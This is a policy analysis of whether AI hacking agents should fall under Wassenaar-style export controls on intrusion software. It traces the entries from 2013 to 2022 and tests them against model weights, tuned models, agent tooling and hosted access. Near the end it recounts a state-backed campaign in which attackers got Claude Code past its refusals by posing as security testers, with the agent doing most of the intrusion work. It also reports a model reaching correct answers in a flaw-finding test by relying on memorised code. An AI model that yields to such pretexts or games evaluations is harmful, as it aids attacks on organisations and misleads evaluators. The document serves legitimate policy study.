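# Should AI hacking agents fall under Wassenaar-style export controls on intrusion software?

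## The intrusion-software controls and how they changed, 2013 to 2022

Export controls on intrusion software require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain hacking tools abroad. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms and sensitive technology, added these tools to their common list in December 2013, largely because firms were selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls predate AI hacking agents, which are AI models joined to tools and instructions that let them find and exploit software flaws with little human direction. Whether such agents belong under the same licensing system depends a good deal on wording that negotiators wrote with spyware servers in mind, then rewrote after security researchers protested.

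### How a Wassenaar listing becomes law

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states kept military technology from the Soviet bloc, in 1996. It has 42 participating states (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*), including the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and Ukraine, but not China or Israel. Members keep one list of munitions and one of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technical information that have civilian uses as well as military or security ones. They change the lists by consensus at a plenary meeting each December.

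The Wassenaar lists do not bind companies directly. Each state writes them into its own law and decides which sales to license. No member can veto another's sale, which Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, treat as the main break with COCOM. The European Union copies the dual-use list into a regulation that applies in every member state, and added the intrusion-software entries in 2014. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopts the entries under nearly the same numbers, so Wassenaar's 4.D.4 becomes 4D004. At least 22 states outside both the EU and the Arrangement, including Israel, also apply one of the two lists.

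Emailing software to a customer abroad counts as an export. American law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, so a professor can make one by sharing controlled source code with a foreign student. A catch-all control covers items that are not on any control list. The likely use or user triggers the licence requirement, usually when the authorities tell an exporter that a particular sale concerns them. In 2022 Britain widened its catch-all to cover unlisted items meant for the police, security services or intelligence bodies of embargoed destinations, and added China to those destinations.

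One exemption runs through the whole system and will matter later. Software in the public domain is outside the lists, whatever it can do.

### What the 2013 text covers

A program counts as intrusion software only if it meets both parts of a definition that still applies. BIS published the full definition in the Federal Register in May 2015, in its proposal *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

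One half of the definition requires that the software be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat the protective countermeasures of a computer or network-capable device, which includes phones and smart meters. Monitoring tools are products that track activity on a device, such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion-detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for ensuring that code runs safely. The notes give as examples data execution prevention, which stops a processor from running code out of memory meant for data; address space layout randomisation, which shuffles locations in memory so that an attacker cannot predict them; and sandboxing, which runs a program in an isolated environment.

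The other half of the definition requires the software to extract data from the device, alter data on it, or change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run. The definition exempts some software that would otherwise qualify: hypervisors (which run virtual machines), debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, digital rights management software, and programs that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device.

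Ruohonen and Kimppa think this definition is broad enough to catch vulnerability scanners and even firewalls, since those also extract data. That seems to overlook the definition's stealth requirement, because firewalls aren't designed to hide from security tools. Their stronger point is that many flaws are errors of logic, which an attacker can exploit without feeding in outside instructions.

The negotiators defined intrusion software but left it off the control list. Entry 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components, and entry 4.D.4 covers software. Both apply only to items specially built or adapted for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. Together the two entries describe the command and delivery platform. Entry 4.E.1.c covers technology (technical information) for developing intrusion software. Standard companion entries cover the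 software and know-how for building the platform. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* cites experts who helped draft the text as saying that the negotiators left out intrusion software itself because controlling malware would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples.

FinFisher, a spyware suite which its maker marketed to secret police agencies, is easy to classify. It exploits weak software-update procedures to install a program on a target's machine. That program is intrusion software, which has no entry of its own on the control list. The server that builds the program, delivers it and sends it commands is a command and delivery platform, which falls under 4.A.5 or 4.D.4. People who negotiated the text told Just Security, a law and security site, that they had exactly this sort of product in mind.

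By contrast, no entry covers a researcher's proof-of-concept exploit, a short piece of code that shows a flaw is real, at least in America. Such an exploit will often meet the definition of intrusion software, because it typically makes the vulnerable program run something its developers never intended. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, guidance from early 2022, confirm that a researcher may send exploit code privately to a foreign vendor without a licence, and that code which is itself intrusion software stays outside the entries even if it can also deliver or control other intrusion software. An unpublished explanation of how to build such code may need a licence, because it is 4.E.1.c technology.

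Other governments read the same entries differently. Bromley and Brockmann report that some consider transfers of exploits to be covered, and they heard the same from a company that develops exploits for government and private customers. The same exploit can therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another.

Penetration-testing frameworks are a borderline case. Security staff use them to launch real attacks on networks whose owners have agreed to it, and the frameworks do much of what the FinFisher server does. In its 2022 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept tools specially designed to launch intrusion software inside the controls, and left out port scanners, packet sniffers and vulnerability scanners that find a flaw without exploiting it. How the rules apply to a framework also depends on factors that have little to do with how dangerous it is. Metasploit,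 a well-known framework, is outside the lists because it is open source. A commercial framework with working encryption stays under older encryption entries, but becomes a 4D004 item if the encryption is removed. A tester who runs the framework from a server in the United States against a client abroad exports nothing, although a copy downloaded to the client's network could need a licence.

Writers at Just Security accepted the negotiators' account of their aims but objected to the text. They doubted that anyone could separate a rootkit, software that hides an intruder and keeps control of the machine, from the code that installs it. They also questioned how to distinguish code specially designed to install intrusion software from code that simply installs software.

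### The American proposal of 2015 and the protest

BIS normally puts a new Wassenaar entry into American law the following year. This time it hesitated over the effect on defensive work and asked for public comment first. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, calls this a break with tradition. In its proposal of 20 May 2015, BIS admitted that it did not know what the impact would be.

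The terms were strict, requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports for the American government. BIS would look favourably on applications for American subsidiaries in most countries, for commercial partners in a group of friendly states, and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge the rest case by case, with human rights as one consideration, but would apply a presumption of denial to anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. Applicants would have to explain how their product kept such functions out, and hand over source code on request.

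BIS meant to soften this with broad licences for some users. But in the same notice, it said it understood the entries to cover penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". That interpretation alarmed people who did such research for a living.

BIS later put the number of comments at almost 300, though Akin Gump reports more than 300 and the counter on the proposal's web page shows 264. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, the objectors included Google, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and a coalition of security companies that included FireEye and Synack. Civil society was divided, as human rights groups had pushed for the 2013 entries.

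Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, gave BIS a long list of ordinary work that he believed would need a licence (Bratus 2015). Many of the graduate students he worked with were foreign nationals, and his group could examine smart-grid devices only under non-disclosure agreements. Explaining an unpublished flaw in one of these devices to a foreign student would be a deemed export. Malware sandboxes, the sealed environments where antivirus companies study captured malware by running it, communicate with intrusion software by design. Participants in hacking competitions and training courses write and deliver intrusion software. Cisco had recently released a tool that exploited a weakness in the Teslacrypt ransomware so that victims could recover their files, and software to deliver such a tool seemed to fit the entry too. Bratus also raised automatic exploit generation, then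 a promising research field, in which a program proves that a flaw matters by writing a working exploit for it.

BIS tried to calm this by publishing answers that summer. It said that information on how to search for vulnerabilities would stay uncontrolled, including information on fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected inputs to see what breaks. Information needed to make an exploit defeat protections reliably would be controlled. Bratus replied that reliability was what vendors cared about, since they give low priority to flaws that existing protections already limit. He argued more generally that controlling automation would favour attackers, because defenders have to work at the scale of whole organisations.

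Some of his examples are stronger than others. He cited Metasploit and Nmap as threatened, but both are free public tools, and the rules do not cover published tools. The sandbox problem came from the words "communication with", which negotiators soon deleted. His complaint about exploit generation is stronger because it rested on the word "generation", which is still in the controls.

Soon after the 2013 agreement, when the first worries surfaced, the drafters told Privacy International and Just Security that they had never aimed to control research. They wanted to curb the trade in surveillance systems, and an item would be controlled only if it was specially designed for that purpose, not merely because an attacker could use it. Privacy International remained unsure whether penetration-testing products were covered. There is no reason to doubt the drafters' sincerity, but their intentions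 did not bind the agencies that had to apply the text, and in 2015 BIS read it as covering proprietary research.

### The 2017 rewrite

The United States went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to change the underlying text instead of amending its own proposal. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, it tried and failed to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether. The changes it did obtain appeared in December 2017, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) contains the resulting text.

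| Entry (American number) | 2013 | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 (4A005), systems and equipment | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 (4D004), software | Same functions as 4.A.5 | Same new wording, plus an exclusion for update software |
| 4.E.1.c (4E001.c), technology | Development of intrusion software | Same, plus an exclusion for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |

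"Command and control" is narrower than "operation" and "communication". It means giving orders to software on a machine, which fits the FinFisher console but does not obviously fit a sandbox used to observe malware. The update exclusion exists because an ordinary updater also changes code on a remote machine. It applies only if the system's owner or administrator has authorised the update and the update does not leave behind intrusion software or a platform for it.

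The disclosure exclusion addressed the most prominent complaint, but it has limits. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the same sort of people. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover two researchers who compare notes on an exploit when neither has a role in fixing the product. It also applies only to technology, so it doesn't cover a company that sends the platform itself to a colleague abroad, even during an incident.

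### The 2021 rule and License Exception ACE

BIS published its second attempt on 21 October 2021 and postponed its effective date from 19 January to 7 March 2022. The baseline is much like that of the 2015 proposal, with a licence still required to export the platform and the technology anywhere except Canada. But BIS left out the regional-stability ground, which had carried the presumption of denial, and added License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which allows most of these exports without an application.

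An exporter first has to determine whether the product is a "cybersecurity item." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports ACE Flowchart* goes through the control list entries one by one and directs encryption products and covert listening devices to separate rules. If the product still counts as a cybersecurity item, the exporter checks whether the exception applies. The tests below follow the exception's current text, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

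ACE is limited first by destination. It cannot be used for exports to countries in groups E:1 and E:2, which the United States embargoes or lists as state sponsors of terrorism. This applies even to exports for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, although technology shared for those purposes is outside the controls and does not need the exception.

ACE excludes government users, including anyone acting on a government's behalf, from countries in group D. These are the countries that raise American concerns over national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. Narrow exemptions apply to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident-response teams may receive cybersecurity items, and their police and courts may receive digital traces of an attack on certain favoured private victims.

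Among private users, ACE by default excludes only those in country groups D:1, which includes China and Russia, and D:5, and the exemptions are wide. The platform and the technology may go to subsidiaries of American companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions, and to any private user for genuine vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Deemed exports to private individuals are also exempt, which removes much of Bratus's concern. He could now discuss controlled source code with a Chinese graduate student, provided the student was not acting for a government.

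The last test for ACE is the item's intended use, and it applies to every destination, including allies. An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without the owner's authorisation.

A case from the 2022 guidance shows how the tests interact. An American specialist plans to train the incident responders of a corporate partner based in a D:1 country. ACE covers this training. The partner then mentions that a few local officials will attend, perhaps with technical consultants who work for them. The specialist now needs a licence, even though the slides and software haven't changed.

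The rule drew only 12 comments, and BIS amended it on 26 May 2022. The final rule (Federal Register, 2022) replaced a vague definition of government user with a detailed one that covers, for example, telecoms companies in which a state controls a quarter of the votes. BIS also added the rule's purpose test to the encryption exception, because encryption products follow their own rules and an exporter could otherwise have escaped the test by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

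BIS refused other requests. One company warned that researchers would have to check a foreign colleague's government ties before talking to that colleague. BIS agreed that this would sometimes happen and considered the burden acceptable. Others wanted the disclosure exclusion to cover routine sharing of exploits among researchers. BIS left the definition unchanged, answering that much of what they described, such as accounts of attackers' tactics, was not controlled anyway. That answer does not fully address their concern, since detailed instructions for making an exploit are controlled.

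BIS expected the burden to be tiny. For the new entries, it forecast 1,010 shipments a year under ACE and 50 that would need a licence. Adding 120 shipments under older entries brought the total to 170 applications, at a cost of $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better estimate. The figure deserves little weight either way, because BIS had no trade data for the new entries and based its forecast on total American telecoms and computing exports. It also counted only the half-hour needed to fill in each form, not the time spent finding out whether a form is necessary.

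That work remains. Companies and researchers told Bromley and Brockmann that they are still unsure how the entries apply when a tester writes an exploit to probe a client's defences and no disclosure follows. The exception in the online code of August 2026 still has its May 2022 wording.

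## Whether the present wording covers AI hacking agents, and what an extension would say

The present entries cover some parts of an AI hacking agent but probably miss the general model inside it. The list Wassenaar members published in December 2025 keeps the 2017 wording. As Bromley and Brockmann quote it, that wording applies the controls to items "specially designed" for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. This suits a product with one purpose, but an agent is harder to classify, partly because a company can export it in pieces. The company might send the model's weights (its learned numbers), a version of the model tuned for hacking, or only the tools and instructions that turn a model into an agent. It might also keep the whole system in its own country and sell access, or sell only the exploits.

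### The wording applied to five exports

In a backgrounder on AI for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann warns that some states apply the "specially designed" test for software strictly and others leniently.

To be covered, technology must be "required" to achieve the controlled "performance levels, characteristics or functions". The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the American statute says "necessary" where the regulations say "required". "Required" looks like the harder test to meet. A chip maker's internal manual may be necessary for attacking the chip, but it isn't what gets the exploit past the chip's defences.

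The public-domain exemption applies to both, and SIPRI adds that software anyone can buy at retail without restrictions is generally exempt too.

The table applies these tests roughly as BIS reads the entries.

| Export | "Specially designed" software? | "Required" technology? | Exempt if published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general model | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |
| Model tuned to write exploits | Probably | Arguable | Yes |
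| Tools and instructions | Yes if built for hacking, no if general | An unpublished guide to writing exploits may be | Yes |
| Access to a hosted agent | The agent may be, but on the traditional view nobody exports it | Only if the agent's answers contain it | Rarely relevant, since the hosted copy stays private |
| Exploit written by the agent | No American entry; some governments disagree | An explanation sent with it may be | Yes |

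A laboratory that trains a general model does not design it to generate intrusion software, even if the model turns out to be good at doing so. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the downloadable model GLM-5.3, said the model's cyber abilities advanced faster than expected late in training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would be odd to call a model specially designed for abilities that its developer did not fully anticipate.

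The law is more open to argument if the weights are treated as technology. SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar definition of technical data lists "models" alongside blueprints and formulae, and so could conceivably include trained AI models. Mayer Brown finds the word less persuasive because it was in the American definition by 1996, well before anyone had such models in mind. The firm also distinguishes a model from its weights. An American rule of January 2025 extended controls to weights, but the firm says the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology before June 2026.

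Even if model weights count as technology, the controls cover them only if they are technology for something on the list. The closest entry is 4.E.1.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. A general model's weights help with that, but they help just as much with developing accounting software. SIPRI thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test because they have so many uses, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a general model. A government lawyer could reply that the Wassenaar definition allows different products to share required technology. That argument has some merit, but it would bring nearly every capable coding model under an entry meant for exploit-writing know-how. SIPRI says that controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

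Tuning changes the answer because the entries also cover software that has been "modified". SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development, for example in how the developer selected and labelled the training data. Suppose a contractor trains a model on a private collection of exploits and rewards it whenever its code breaks out of a sandbox. The contractor has modified the model to generate intrusion software, so 4.D.4 would seem to apply. It would apply equally to a defensive firm that did the same training to prove that flaws are real. Bratus made this complaint about automatic exploit generation in 2015. The firm's motive matters only later, when it seeks a licence or uses an exception.

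Other kinds of tuning are less clear. A model tuned only to find flaws is probably not covered, since BIS excludes scanners that find a flaw without exploiting it. A developer might also give approved customers a version of a general model that refuses fewer hacking requests. That change adds no new skill, but its whole purpose is to let the model write exploits. A general model's training might also include some hacking exercises among thousands of other tasks. The wording sets no threshold for the share of training that would make such a model specially designed for hacking.

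The tools and instructions are the easiest part to classify. A program that gives a model a target, runs the exploits it writes, and tracks the compromised machines performs the same function as the FinFisher server, and an unpublished version would be a command and delivery platform under 4.D.4. A general kit that lets a model use a command line and a browser would not qualify, even though a user could use it to attack someone else's network. Written instructions on their own are more like technology than software, and an unpublished guide to defeating a phone's protections could fall under 4.E.1.c. Somewhat perversely, the exporter would need a licence for the hacking program, which a competent buyer could probably rewrite, but not for the general model that supplies most of the skill.

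An exploit that an agent writes has the same legal status as one a person writes, so in America only an unpublished explanation of how to build it may need a licence. Agents often deliver the exploit and the explanation together. Some other governments control the exploit itself, though one official told Bromley and Brockmann that it is not controlled when it is part of vulnerability disclosure. An agent can also write a new control server for a customer abroad. That server would be 4.D.4 software, and the company hosting the agent might export it without any employee seeing it.

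AI hacking agents can carry out some attacks without intrusion software. An agent that logs in with a stolen password, or finds a database its owner left open, may take the data without defeating any protective countermeasure in the sense of the definition. An agent built only for such attacks would fall outside 4.D.4, regardless of how much damage it did.

### Why remote access is the hardest case

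A customer abroad can open an account, name a target and wait for results. The model, the tools and any control server stay on the supplier's machines, and only text crosses the border. On the traditional American view, the supplier has exported nothing, even though the customer gets most of what a buyer of the software would get.

BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Under them, a firm could need a licence to email a mediocre exploit-launching tool to a client in Brazil, but not to let the same client use a far better agent through a browser.

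The Commerce Department took the opposite position in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. It had revoked the order by 6 July, when the Shenzhen commerce promotion centre's *Weekly on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) reported the revocation. The revocation did not settle whether the department had the power to issue the order.

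The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress on 30 June 2026, would settle that by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, because otherwise Congress would have no need to grant it. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and a pending bill is not yet the judgment of Congress. The three opinions are stronger evidence because they are the bureau's own reading of its rules. The Act would also cover only remote access to items that are already subject to export rules, so BIS would still have to decide which hacking agents need a licence and for whom.

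According to Bromley and Brockmann, other governments disagree with one another about who the exporter is when software runs in the cloud, which step triggers the licence requirement, and whether using software without downloading it is an export.

A hosted agent also resembles hacking for hire, which export law has never handled well. A hired hacker who works from home sends no controlled item abroad. The lists cover technical assistance, such as training and consulting, if it is required for the development, production or use of a listed item, but they exclude routine technical support. Germany goes further and controls support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported. But an agent that breaks into a network for a customer doesn't teach the customer anything. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that other instruments might suit such services better, and Switzerland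 and several other states already license private security firms. A Swiss-style licence to operate a hosted hacking agent would avoid the question of what crossed the border.

### A new Wassenaar entry

No government appears to have publicly proposed a Wassenaar entry for AI hacking agents. Members discuss changes to the lists in a confidential Experts Group, so an unpublished draft could exist.

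The SIPRI backgrounder makes two related recommendations, though neither proposes extending the controls to AI hacking agents. It suggests new Wassenaar or EU entries for particular sensitive AI technologies, but its example is facial recognition. It also recommends that governments publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software, which would be useful whether or not the lists change.

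The other call comes from the Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain launched in 2024 to address the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Twenty-seven states, including the United States, support its voluntary Code of Practice of April 2025. They undertake to explore "opportunities to update multilateral or domestic export control regimes" so that the controls cover these tools properly. The code does not define the tools, but officials involved have said they are concentrating on spyware, hacking services, and vulnerabilities and exploits. A hacking agent could fit under hacking services or under vulnerabilities and exploits, but the states have undertaken only to explore updates, not to draft a control entry.

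An extension would be hard to draft because of the words "specially designed". If negotiators keep that phrase, the new entry will cover purpose-built agents, most of which 4.D.4 already controls, but miss general models. If they replace it with "capable of", the entry will cover any general model that can write a working exploit, including one that a bank has bought to maintain its payment software. A middle course would control a model only in combination with tools that let it find a flaw, exploit it and keep control of the machine without a person approving each step. That would describe hacking agents fairly well, but it would also describe automated penetration-testing tools, so the entry would need an exclusion for work that a network's owner has authorised. The 2017 disclosure exclusion would not be enough, because it covers technology and not software.

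Any such text would also need Russia's consent.

### China's draft catalogue

The closest thing to a worked model comes from China, which is outside the Arrangement. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of those that firms may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

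China's revision of its export catalogue includes two items that concern hacking. The first is AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted by Xie and Huang (2026) in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue*. Mutating code means altering it, which can help it slip past security tools. China would prohibit exports of this technology on the ground that attackers could use it against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The second is AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which China would restrict by requiring exporters to get a licence.

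These descriptions define the technology by what it does, rather than through platforms as Wassenaar does. The restriction on vulnerability discovery is also broader than anything in the Wassenaar entries. BIS reads those entries as not covering vulnerability discovery, which defenders also depend on.

The draft treats remote access much as the old BIS opinions did. The spokesperson said that a Chinese firm exports a restricted model when it installs the model abroad for local use, but not when it offers the model through an API (a connection that lets customers' programs send requests to a hosted model), an app, a web page or a software subscription. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device do not count as exports either, even though a copy leaves the country. A firm that installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson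 was describing restricted models, so it is unclear whether a firm could sell access to a prohibited malicious-code generator.

Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers stays outside the catalogue. But the spokesperson treated a new open-source release as an export that qualifies for an automatic licence, which would let the firm go ahead almost as soon as it files. China would therefore learn of such releases, usually without stopping them. Wassenaar members get less notice than this under their public-domain exemption.

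The catalogue is of limited value as a model for arms control because it has other aims besides preventing attacks. The draft also restricts or bans exports of solar-cell and gene-therapy technology, and Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) speak of keeping core technologies from leaving the country. The newspaper reports that China would also prohibit exports of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work. Those agents are listed because of the Chinese systems they serve, whether or not they can hack.

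The ministries took comments until 15 November. Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including deals already under way, and state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. According to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the ministry expects the "vast majority" of AI technologies to remain freely exportable after that.

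### Temporary listings, thresholds and catch-all controls

The United States could act without waiting for Wassenaar. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use classification 0Y521, a holding category for items that no regular entry covers. BIS would first decide which technical features concern it, then publish a control based on them. All developers could then see what was covered, which they can't do when BIS sends a letter to a single company. But the listing would bind only those subject to American rules, and BIS would still have to write a definition.

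An extension could use a numerical threshold. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Training compute is fairly easy to count, but it is a weak indicator of hacking ability. A small model trained mainly on exploits could stay under the threshold while a much larger model with no particular hacking ability exceeded it.

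A threshold based on tested ability would match the danger more closely, if officials could agree on the test. EconoTimes reports figures from Anthropic for GLM-5.3 and for one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. A licence requirement for models that succeed at least 10% of the time would cover both models on the first test and neither on the second. A limit of 13% on the first test would separate them, but a gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. Scores also depend on the tools a tester gives the model, so a developer could stay below the limit by submitting a model without tools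 and letting customers add them later.

Catch-all controls avoid the problem of defining the agent. A government could allow exports of a general model to a foreign hospital but block exports of the same model to a foreign intelligence service. Bromley and Brockmann want the Pall Mall states to use such controls more widely for hacking tools that are not on a control list, and the SIPRI backgrounder proposes extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

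A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that Britain has used its widened catch-all to control exports of several kinds of surveillance technology. They found no report of any member state or company ever invoking the EU's catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. The EU provision applies only to items designed for covert surveillance of people, and only where the buyer may use them for repression or serious abuses. It would not cover an agent that a criminal group wanted for robbing banks.

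A catch-all control also depends on somebody knowing who the customer is. It still applies only to exports, so a supplier that sells access to a hosted agent could avoid it in any country that does not count remote use as an export.

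## Whether export controls would keep AI hacking agents from attackers

Even a well-drafted control-list entry would achieve little if attackers could get equally good agents without a licence. The case for control rests on three premises: AI hacking agents give attackers a serious advantage, few enough companies supply them for licensing to limit access, and even a few months' delay is worthwhile because defenders can use it to patch. The evidence that attackers gain a serious advantage is fairly strong. Only the newest models have so few suppliers, however, so much of the case depends on what defenders can do with a few months.

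### What the agents add to an attacker's abilities

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out attacks compared with the leading American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning they could run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

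The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and the two most reliable finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once.

These results probably overstate what an ordinary criminal could do with the American models, because the testers switched off the safeguards in the public versions. The test network was also easier to break into than a well-run bank would be. It had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

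The worry is mainly that the models could help people who lack hacking skills, or skilled people who want to attack many companies at once. Some people doubt that the models add much, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without them. That is true of skilled researchers, but it doesn't show that the models would add little for these attackers.

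Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, raises a better objection. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October, which Lambert took as weakening the case for banning open models. The absence of publicly linked attacks is evidence against predictions of an immediate flood of attacks. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because a victim often can't tell which model wrote an exploit, and the developer has no records of a model running on the attacker's own machines.

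Attackers used an AI agent for hacking in at least one well-documented case before any of these models existed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions, such as whether to go from scanning a network to exploiting it. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and the agent sometimes wasted the group's time by reporting passwords that didn't work.

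An export licence would probably not have stopped this campaign. If the law had treated access to Claude Code as the export of a controlled item, a Chinese government user would have fallen outside License Exception ACE, and BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence. But Anthropic already did not offer Claude in China, and the spies would not have applied under their own names. They got past the model's refusals by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. Most of their other tools were open-source penetration-testing programs, which are outside the control lists because they are public. The campaign ended when Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts.

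A licence could require suppliers to check their customers' identities, which might have made the accounts harder to open, but nationality is difficult to check. When the Commerce Department demanded licences for foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and disabled two models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

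### How long the suppliers stay few

There are few frontier AI companies to license. By comparison, *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for SIPRI, identified 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and other surveillance tools. By July 2026, only four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", though they did not all come from one laboratory. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not limited to a single model family.

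Open-weight models catch up quickly, which makes it harder for export controls to keep AI hacking agents from attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well on 70 short tasks and simulated networks, then compared their release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for the later GLM-5.3, using an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview.

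| Tester | Open-weight model | Performed about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
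| Anthropic, exploit test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

AISI thinks the gap is narrowing, based on its 2025 measurement of 6 to 10 months. Barry's figure for the newer model makes that less certain. The gap seems to be about half a year, with no clear trend.

A lag of half a year can still mean a large difference in ability. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in about 12% of attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 14%. The best models in the July government test managed about half. The comparison is rough because the testers used different set-ups, but it suggests that Z.ai had caught up with the best model of April and not those of July.

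Independent testing also found GLM-5.3 capable. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may do worse on software it has never seen. Irregular saw the same reliance on remembered code in closed models, which casts doubt on flaw-finding scores generally and doesn't suggest that open models are further behind.

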